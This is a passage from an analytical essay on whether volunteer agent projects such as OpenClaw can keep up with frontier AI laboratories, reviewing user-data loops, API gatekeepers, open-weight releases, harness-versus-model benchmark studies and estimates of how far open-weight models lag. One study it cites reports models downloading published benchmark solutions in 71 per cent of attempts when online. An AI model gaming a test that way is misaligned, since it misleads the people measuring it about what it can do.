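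Even when queries are cheap, large firms have an advantage because they can run many more agents. A firm can set a hundred agents to work on different approaches to a problem, while an individual may be able to afford only one. Sharp and colleagues review evidence that more agents can produce better results, with larger gains on harder tasks. The same evidence shows that the gains fall off sharply when the agents are alike, and that a varied group of weaker agents can sometimes beat a single stronger one, which offers some hope to smaller users.

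### Learning from users

A company that sells both a model and an agent can learn from how people use them. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a subscription. The agent presses the wrong button, receives an error and succeeds after the user corrects it. The record of that run contains the mistake, its consequence and the solution. A company with millions of such records can train its next model on them, where its terms allow this. Sharp and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which better agents attract more users, whose data improves the agents again.

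Community projects receive much less data from their users. OpenClaw's foundation receives only a version check from most installations, while the companies whose models its users choose receive every prompt. Users' work with OpenClaw may therefore help a model company more than it helps the project, at least when the company is free to train on those prompts.

There are good reasons to doubt that the loop is decisive. Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of improvement in models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging firms can gain ground if extra data loses its value quickly enough. For example, a model probably learns more from the first thousand failed cancellations than from the next million. AI models also lack the network effects of social media, where people join because their friends have. Communities can learn by sharing skills, without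 training a model.

But both papers reason from how the loop should work and do not measure it in agents, and Korinek and Vipra wrote before agents were in wide use. Large firms also have other data. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while many websites now block the programs that collect text for training. One survey in Korinek and Vipra's review found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's program. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes computing power, which favours the firms that have the most of it.

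### Services that agents must reach

An agent cannot reschedule a meeting without access to the calendar, however good its model and harness are. Sharp and colleagues therefore count cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions among the gatekeepers to agents' capabilities. These companies decide who may use their application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests data or actions from another. They could give their own agents unrestricted access and charge outside agents, slow them down or refuse them.

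Some gatekeepers have their own agents or models to favour. Google develops frontier models, designs chips and runs Gmail. Meta develops models and owns WhatsApp, which many people use to talk to OpenClaw. Economists call owning several stages of production vertical integration. It can benefit customers, because one firm takes a single profit margin where several firms would each have added their own. It can also let a firm that is strong at one stage shut out competitors at another, and downloading an open-weight model doesn't protect against this.

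Access is fairly wide now, as OpenClaw's 29 chat channels show. Shops and other services also have a reason to admit agents, because turning them away may lose their owners' orders. Sharp and colleagues expect open standards and interoperability rules to ease the problem. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from public utility law, which requires suppliers to treat similar customers alike, and note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act could impose such duties on the largest platforms. These remedies depend on governments, so a community cannot produce them by writing better software.

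### What published weights leave in few hands

Several of these replies rely on firms that publish their weights, often for commercial reasons. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving away its Llama models. It also started out behind the leading laboratories. Korinek and Vipra argue that a free model was its only way to matter in the market, and that competition had in effect pushed the price to zero. A free model can also weaken rivals that depend on selling access to theirs. Llama's licence, however, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a condition aimed at competing social networks.

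David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that people expect too much of open releases. They examine the models, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to make an AI system. An open release can let outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it, but it does not give them the computing power to make another or the money to pay workers who label data and rate a model's answers. Free software frameworks can also benefit the companies that sponsor them. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, and people who learn these tools produce work that fits easily into those companies' systems. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies use the language of openness to influence regulation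 in their favour.

The argument for concentration is strongest on who can create models, since even a full release such as Olmo 3 does not supply the chips needed to train one. It is weaker on the power to refuse service, because users keep their copies of published models. It is also weaker on prices, because a published model limits what closed competitors can charge for similar performance, whatever its publisher's motives. But a firm that published its weights because it was behind has less reason to release the next model once it catches up.

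### Models that are not for sale

Comparisons between open and closed models normally include only models that the public can use, so they understate the closed laboratories' lead whenever those laboratories hold their models back for longer than open-weight laboratories do. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, if only because a new model needs months of testing. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in June, while another laboratory finishes an equally good open-weight model in August and releases it in October. The releases are four months apart, but the company finished its model seven months earlier.

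Some models may stay private for much longer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

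A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A company with better internal models can write code and run experiments faster than its competitors. It therefore improves its models faster and may pull further ahead, unless progress becomes harder at the same rate. Amodei takes this possibility seriously enough to propose legal speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A community project cannot join such a loop by downloading models, because the models that drive it are unreleased.

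So far the evidence suggests that no laboratory has escaped its rivals in this way. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei knows Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not those of other companies. Anthropic is also slowing itself down by postponing training of its next model from November to January. A competitor that releases a comparable model in the meantime would take customers from Anthropic, so any single company has a reason not to hold back for long.

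The pause makes public comparisons harder to interpret. While Anthropic withholds new models, open-weight laboratories can catch up with the last model it released, so the measured lag behind Anthropic will shrink even if the company's internal lead is growing.

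## How much of an agent's performance comes from the model

Anthropic's decision to hold back new models matters to the owner of an OpenClaw agent only if a stronger model would make that agent noticeably better. Volunteers can reach the frontier without the withheld models if an agent's ability comes mostly from its harness, because they can write better software themselves. If the model matters more, they depend on whoever trains the best one.

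To measure how much of an agent's performance comes from the model, researchers run the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks, then run several models in the same harness, and compare how much the scores vary. The answer depends heavily on which models and harnesses they test. If the models are close in ability, for example, the harness will account for more of the difference in scores. Published results range from the harness mattering several times as much as the model to it making almost no difference.

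### Studies that find large harness effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for the harness, arguing that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often affects performance more than the model does. If a command fails, for example, the harness determines whether the model sees the error message at once, several steps later or never, and even a better model cannot correct an error it hasn't been shown.

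To test this, they built three harnesses and ran three models twice in each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests fixing real software bugs. The minimal harness could not shorten a long history, retry a failed tool or check the model's work. The improved one compressed the history and retried failed tools. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

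| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. Measured as variance, the harness effect was 7.8 times as large as the model effect. The models' ranking also changed with the harness, with GPT-5.4 leading in the minimal one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. But Zhang and colleagues picked these three models because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so the experiment cannot show how much an agent would gain from a much stronger model.

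The harness can matter even more in specialist work. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where in a tissue different genes are active. Over three runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4 per cent in a basic harness, 48.1 per cent in Claude Code and 61.7 per cent in a harness from LatchBio, the researchers' own company. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.1 per cent in Claude Code, more than Opus did in the basic harness. In quality control, which involves filtering out unreliable measurements, LatchBio's harness raised Opus's success rate from 21.7 to 55.8 per cent. LatchBio made both the test and the winning harness, so its developers knew what kinds of problem to prepare for. This makes the comparison less neutral, but von Hippel's lead users have the same advantage when they build tools for their own work.

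Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the choice of harness had large effects on how accurately agents answered general-assistant questions, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, a simple loop and two that separate planning from action. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points excluding runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. The simple loop had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools and not from the planning.

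*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the agents that volunteers build. It tested seven harnesses, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, on 300 office and programming tasks. In a typical task, the agent must update some records and write a report that agrees with them. Automatic checks give partial credit for each finished part, and a prohibited action reduces the score to zero. Ten models attempted the 274 general tasks, and seven of them also attempted the other 26, which involve images or other non-text material.

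| Harness | Average score | Tasks with full credit | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 66.3 | 27.0% | $0.242 |
| Hermes Agent | 65.8 | 26.6% | $0.244 |
| OpenClaw | 65.5 | 27.1% | $0.153 |
| Claude Code | 65.5 | 24.6% | $0.174 |
| Codex | 65.3 | 23.8% | $0.222 |
| Goose | 62.0 | 26.1% | $0.277 |
| Nanobot | 59.7 | 24.1% | $0.435 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise how much the harness can matter for a particular model. With GLM-5.3, the agent earned full credit on 35.8 per cent of general tasks in OpenCode and 22.3 per cent in Codex. The small model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and only 25.9 in Goose. Yet the average scores of the first five harnesses in the table are within one point of one another. Two of the five, Claude Code and Codex, come from companies that train frontier models but have no lead over the other three. The figures for single models are uncertain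 because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. The harness averages are less uncertain because each covers about 2,900 attempts.

### Studies that find small ones

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested whether models would perform better in their developers' own harnesses. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It normally uses two general harnesses. ReAct is a plain loop, while Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models.

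Neither company harness produced a clear gain. METR estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the results many times on random samples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget of eight million tokens in case it was too small, but the result barely changed. METR also points out that people mostly use these products interactively and often check on the work, whereas in its tests the agent works alone. In many runs GPT-5 finished by offering further help, even though no user was present.

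Harness effects were also small in investment banking. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had bankers design 100 tasks for *BankerToolBench*. The tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, took people five hours on average. The researchers ran two models three times in each of three open-source harnesses, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Differences between models could be much larger. When every model ran in OpenCode, GPT-5.2 outscored xAI's Grok 4 on 98 per cent of the tasks.

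*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks from a widely used programming test, then ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642. One of its three harnesses was Pi, the basis of OpenClaw's agent loop. The figures in brackets are the number of tasks solved out of the 51 hardest.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
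| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between success and failure each factor explained. The harness accounted for 0.3 per cent and the model for 2.7 per cent. Differences between tasks accounted for 32 per cent, and almost all the rest was variation between individual attempts.

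The figure of 2.7 per cent depends largely on which models Dan and colleagues compared, so it doesn't show that the model hardly matters. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were almost equally good and close to a perfect score, which left little variation for the choice of model to explain. A recalculation from the published pass rates without Inkling, the weakest of the three, puts the model's share below 0.1 per cent. On the 51 hardest tasks, the same calculation with all three models gives about 12 per cent for the model and 1 per cent for the harness. Those tasks were selected partly because some models had failed them, which exaggerates the differences between models. Even so, with Inkling included, the model explains roughly ten times as much as the harness.

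### The rerun as a control

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so an agent rarely takes the same steps twice. One run may open the right file first, while another spends many steps on the wrong one. Two runs of the same agent can therefore get different scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Many harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once and report gains smaller than 6 points.

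Liu and Han propose rerunning the same model in the same harness as a control. If switching to a new harness changes the results no more than a rerun does, there is no reason to credit the new harness for the difference.

They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Their hardest set was the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human reviewers expected to take more than an hour. They cut off internet access because, in early trials with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution in 71 per cent of attempts. Each number below counts the tasks passed in one complete run. If a cell has more than one number, those after the first are from reruns.

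| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

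The choice of model affected results much more than the choice of harness. Across each row of the table, where only the harness changes, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 tasks and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 to 15. The largest difference between harnesses was 7 tasks, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Down each column, where only the model changes, Opus 5.5 passed at least 22 more tasks than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Even its worst run beat the best run of any other model by 9 tasks. None of these harnesses could make a weak model perform like a strong one. The table does not measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are cheaper versions of stronger models.

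HY4-Preview's results show why reruns matter. In the first round, the model passed 26 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 21 in OpenCode, an 11-point difference. In the second round, it passed 24 tasks in all three harnesses.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. At the median, a rerun changed 13 per cent of outcomes, a new harness also changed 13 per cent, and a new model changed 26 per cent. They then checked whether each harness had tasks that only it could solve. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which one harness solved a task and another failed it in both rounds. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and a different one succeeded each time in the other 7, which is close to what chance would predict.

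Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a gap of 13 points only about half the time. They therefore ran four of the models on another 445 tasks, enough to detect a gap of 5 points 80 per cent of the time. Averaged over those models, Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a program with a core of about a hundred lines, differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

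Some harness effects survived this scrutiny, but they depended on the model. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached its maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

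### Why the results differ

Many of the largest effects appear when one harness lacks something basic that another provides. The most extreme case in this literature involves an adapter, the code that connects a harness to a test. According to Liu and Han, one harness in Zheng and colleagues' *Claw-SWE-bench* scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Such a test partly measures how carefully the researchers connected each harness. Qwen3.8-27B's poor results in Goose are a similar case. In the runs Yao and colleagues inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose did not offer, nearly all of them attempts to read a file with "read" or "read_file". Other models read the same files through Goose's shell.

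A harness can be small without lacking anything important, as mini-SWE-agent's results show. Its only tool, the shell, lets a model do almost anything on a computer. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps with mini-SWE-agent and 104 with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, which penalises a harness that needs many steps and may explain part of their minimal harness's low scores.

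The choice of models affects the comparison just as much. Researchers who compare similar models will find that the model has little effect, whichever harnesses they use. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were similar, as were two of the three in Dan and colleagues'. Liu and Han cite a wider comparison, *Agents' Last Exam* by Sun and colleagues, in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Those were mostly single runs, but the gap between the two figures is larger than the usual variation between reruns.

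Weak models also tend to gain more from a good harness. In *Harness-Bench*, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The pattern is clearest in very small models, which matter to people who want to run agents entirely on a home computer. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for such models that checks the files an agent has produced and prevents the agent from stopping if required work is missing. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in Goose, the best of three rivals. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.941 in Mingbird and 0.896 in OpenCode, the best rival at that size, a difference that could be due to chance.

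Wang and Huang then switched off most of Mingbird's completion checks, and the small model's score on a separate set of tasks fell from 0.861 to 0.710. Telling the model in its prompt to check its own work did not close the gap between Mingbird and its rivals. A larger model apparently does much of the work that a small one needs the harness to do. Wang and Huang built both the harness and the main test, but Mingbird came first or joint first in all three parts of an independent test.

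Starace's results do not fit this pattern. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, yet on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the planning harnesses than the weaker Claude models did. The difference in tools may be responsible, but the kind of task could also matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it did in *Beyond the Model*, which compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on several kinds of programming. For repairing reported bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest, and it was 0.6 points with DeepSeek's strongest model.

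The relationship reversed when the agent had to write a whole program that behaved like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On this task, only the strongest models reliably benefited from the more elaborate harness.

| Harness | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Score with Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.76 | 52.33 |
| OpenCode | 52.48 | 51.68 |
| NanoHarness | 51.35 | 50.25 |
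| mini-SWE-agent | 45.14 | 42.88 |

On this work, a better harness raised scores by 7 to 9 points, more than the difference between the two models. But the open-source OpenCode came within one point of Claude Code, and NanoHarness, which Hu and colleagues made by adding five components to mini-SWE-agent, achieved most of the gain. The most useful additions were dedicated file-handling tools and helper agents with task-specific instructions. Compressing the history lowered both models' scores by about 4 to 5 points when added alone, probably because it removed details that the agent needed later. Good harness design therefore improves performance on long, open-ended projects, and small teams can produce it.

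Harnesses often differ more in cost than in success. In Liu and Han's tests, each hard task that GLM-5.3-Flash solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens of the three because the model took so many steps.

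These costs matter to individuals who pay for every token. OpenClaw had the lowest average cost in *Harness-Bench*, at about 15 cents a task. Hermes Agent scored almost the same but used 310,000 tokens per task, compared with OpenClaw's 178,000, which supports users' complaints about Hermes Agent's token use.

### Training a model and a harness together

A company that makes both the model and the harness might gain an advantage by training the model inside that harness. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many tasks with the harness's tools, then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. As the model learns to solve the tasks, it may also learn habits specific to that harness, such as its tool names, its format for file edits and the way it reports errors. Another harness might offer the same operations under different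 names, as Goose did for Qwen3.8-27B. Outsiders cannot repeat this training on a closed model.

Such habits can be strong. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. Before that training, the models' scores varied far less across harnesses. Yao and colleagues cite *AgencyBench*, which found that closed models did best in their own makers' agent software.

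If the same thing happened with leading commercial models, they should do clearly better in their makers' harnesses. In most of the direct comparisons they do not:

- Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, a lead that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.
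- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex on the general tasks in *Harness-Bench* and 73.1 in OpenClaw.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of 19 to 23 that it achieved in the other three.

Tasks with images may be an exception. On the 26 such tasks in *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra both had their best scores in Codex, while Kimi K3 and Google's Gemma-4-31B had their worst there. Terra scored 70.5 in Codex and 50.3 in OpenClaw. OpenAI fitting its models and Codex to each other would explain its models' results, but 26 tasks and a single run are weak evidence.

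Another limitation is that METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI adapted for programming agents. METR thinks that version might be much better at using Codex, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Dan and colleagues ran the newest models in only one harness each, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, so their scores don't show whether either model would do as well in an open harness.

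A laboratory would also find it hard to fully protect an advantage from joint training. Developers of an open harness can copy the tool names and formats that a model expects, and Codex's harness is open source. A laboratory that sells access to its model has a reason to make it work well in other people's software. The advantage would be easiest to protect if the laboratory trained its model on a hidden or frequently changing part of its own product, but these studies do not establish that any laboratory has gained much from doing so.

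### Equal harnesses and unequal models

On these tests, open harnesses roughly match those of the companies that train the leading models. This supports the claim made most confidently in the community case, that volunteers and small groups can write the software around a model. It also makes the model more important, because when anyone can download a harness about as good as the best, most of the remaining difference between agents comes from the model.

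In *Harness-Bench*, OpenClaw averaged 58.3 on general tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 73.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The five leading harnesses differed by at most 3.3 points when they all used GPT-5.6 Sol. A better harness might help more than a better model when an agent runs a small model on a home computer or does specialist work such as spatial biology.

The tests cover only part of what personal agents do. They start from fixed files and end when the task is finished, while an OpenClaw agent may accumulate memories and skills for months and respond to messages from several people. A harness could be much better or worse at these things without affecting the scores. Yao and colleagues also tested a version of OpenClaw from May 2026, before the extensive changes in version 2.0. For the kinds of work researchers have measured, though, a community cannot make up for a much weaker model by improving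 the harness, so how close its agents come to the frontier depends mainly on which models it can obtain.

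## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

The strongest model an OpenClaw owner can download is a few months behind the strongest one they can rent. This lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Recent estimates range from about two months to ten, and much of the spread comes from which tests researchers use and how they calculate the lag.

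### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a public closed model had an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points.

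An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one, so the lag on release day understates how far behind a downloaded model will usually be. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and 194 days behind by 3 November. The next day, Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind.

Closed models also improve in jumps, and an open-weight model often scores between two successive closed models. Suppose closed models A and B score 60 per cent in January and 75 per cent in May on the same test, and an open-weight model scores 72 per cent in July. By Raschka's rule the lag is two months, because B was the first closed model to score at least 72 per cent. But the open-weight model still trails B, and measured from A, the best closed model it has beaten, the lag is six months. A third method times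 each five-point threshold separately, which gives a lag of six months at 60 per cent and two months at 65 and 70.

These choices can double the estimated lag for the same pair of models. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a rival, R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that R1 still trailed by 12.1 points on their own set of tests. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to close that gap, with an updated R1 in May 2025.

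### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. It put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The index provides scores for most models even if they haven't all taken the same tests, but it averages over skills in which the lag may differ widely.

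Cybersecurity is one such skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range of lags in its own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

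A downloadable model can be further behind closed ones in security than on general tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's model comparable in security to a closed model from June, about five months before Moonshot published the weights. On Raschka's general scale, the model was two months behind on the day of publication.

The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, which timed each score threshold separately, found lags of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data, and both are less likely when they have never seen the questions. Some of the difference may come from how the models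 are tested. Researchers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's score.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
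| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The pattern suggests that lags are shortest on broad indexes and public tests, and that anyone using a downloadable model for unusual work should expect a longer one.

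Safeguards can distort the comparison in the other direction by lowering a closed model's score. In Moonshot AI's published results, Kimi K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored 35. But Fable 5 triggered "fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks, and Moonshot's paper *Kimi K3* acknowledges that these may have lowered Fable 5's score. On FrontierSWE, another programming test, Fable 5 led by 86.6 to 81.2.

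Users' experience also suggests that benchmarks understate how far downloadable models lag. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their combined tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Moonshot has an incentive to present K3 well, but in its announcement it acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models caught up with each era's first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras, chosen in hindsight, are weak evidence for a general pattern. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the lag growing since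 January 2025, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and its December results suggest that it has held roughly steady since. The differences between methods are larger than any of these changes.

### Points, months and task length

A gap in index points measures how much better the best closed model is today. A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model was as good as today's open-weight one. The two are linked by the speed of the frontier:

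```
lag in months ≈ gap in points / points the frontier gains per month
```

If frontier models improve faster, open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points widens. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, but the average lag was only four months.

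The gap in points and the lag in time can change separately. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025. The best public model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. When neither side releases a better model, the gap in points stays the same while the lag grows daily.

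The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes its central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of that uncertainty probably shifts all models' scores together, so the order of the models is more reliable than the individual scores.

Neither points nor months tell an owner what an agent can do. Task length, which METR's time horizon measures, is closer to that. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a lag corresponds to a ratio between two horizons:

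```
ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)
```

With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the exponent is 0.8 and the ratio is 1.74. If the best closed model can handle four-hour tasks, the open-weight one can handle tasks of about 2 hours 18 minutes. The doubling time is an assumption here, and the result depends on it:

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 4 months |
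|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 6.5 months | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 4.8 |

If the lag stays constant, so does the ratio of the task lengths the two models can handle, but the difference in hours grows. In the example, the closed model starts 1.7 hours ahead. Eleven months later, after two doublings, the closed model can handle 16-hour tasks and the open-weight model 9.2-hour tasks, so the lead is 6.8 hours.

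These ratios are arithmetic, and researchers have not measured them for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the last open-weight model in its list of updates is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A shorter horizon also doesn't mean a model is slightly worse at every task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks close to that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

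### Why followers improve and still stay behind

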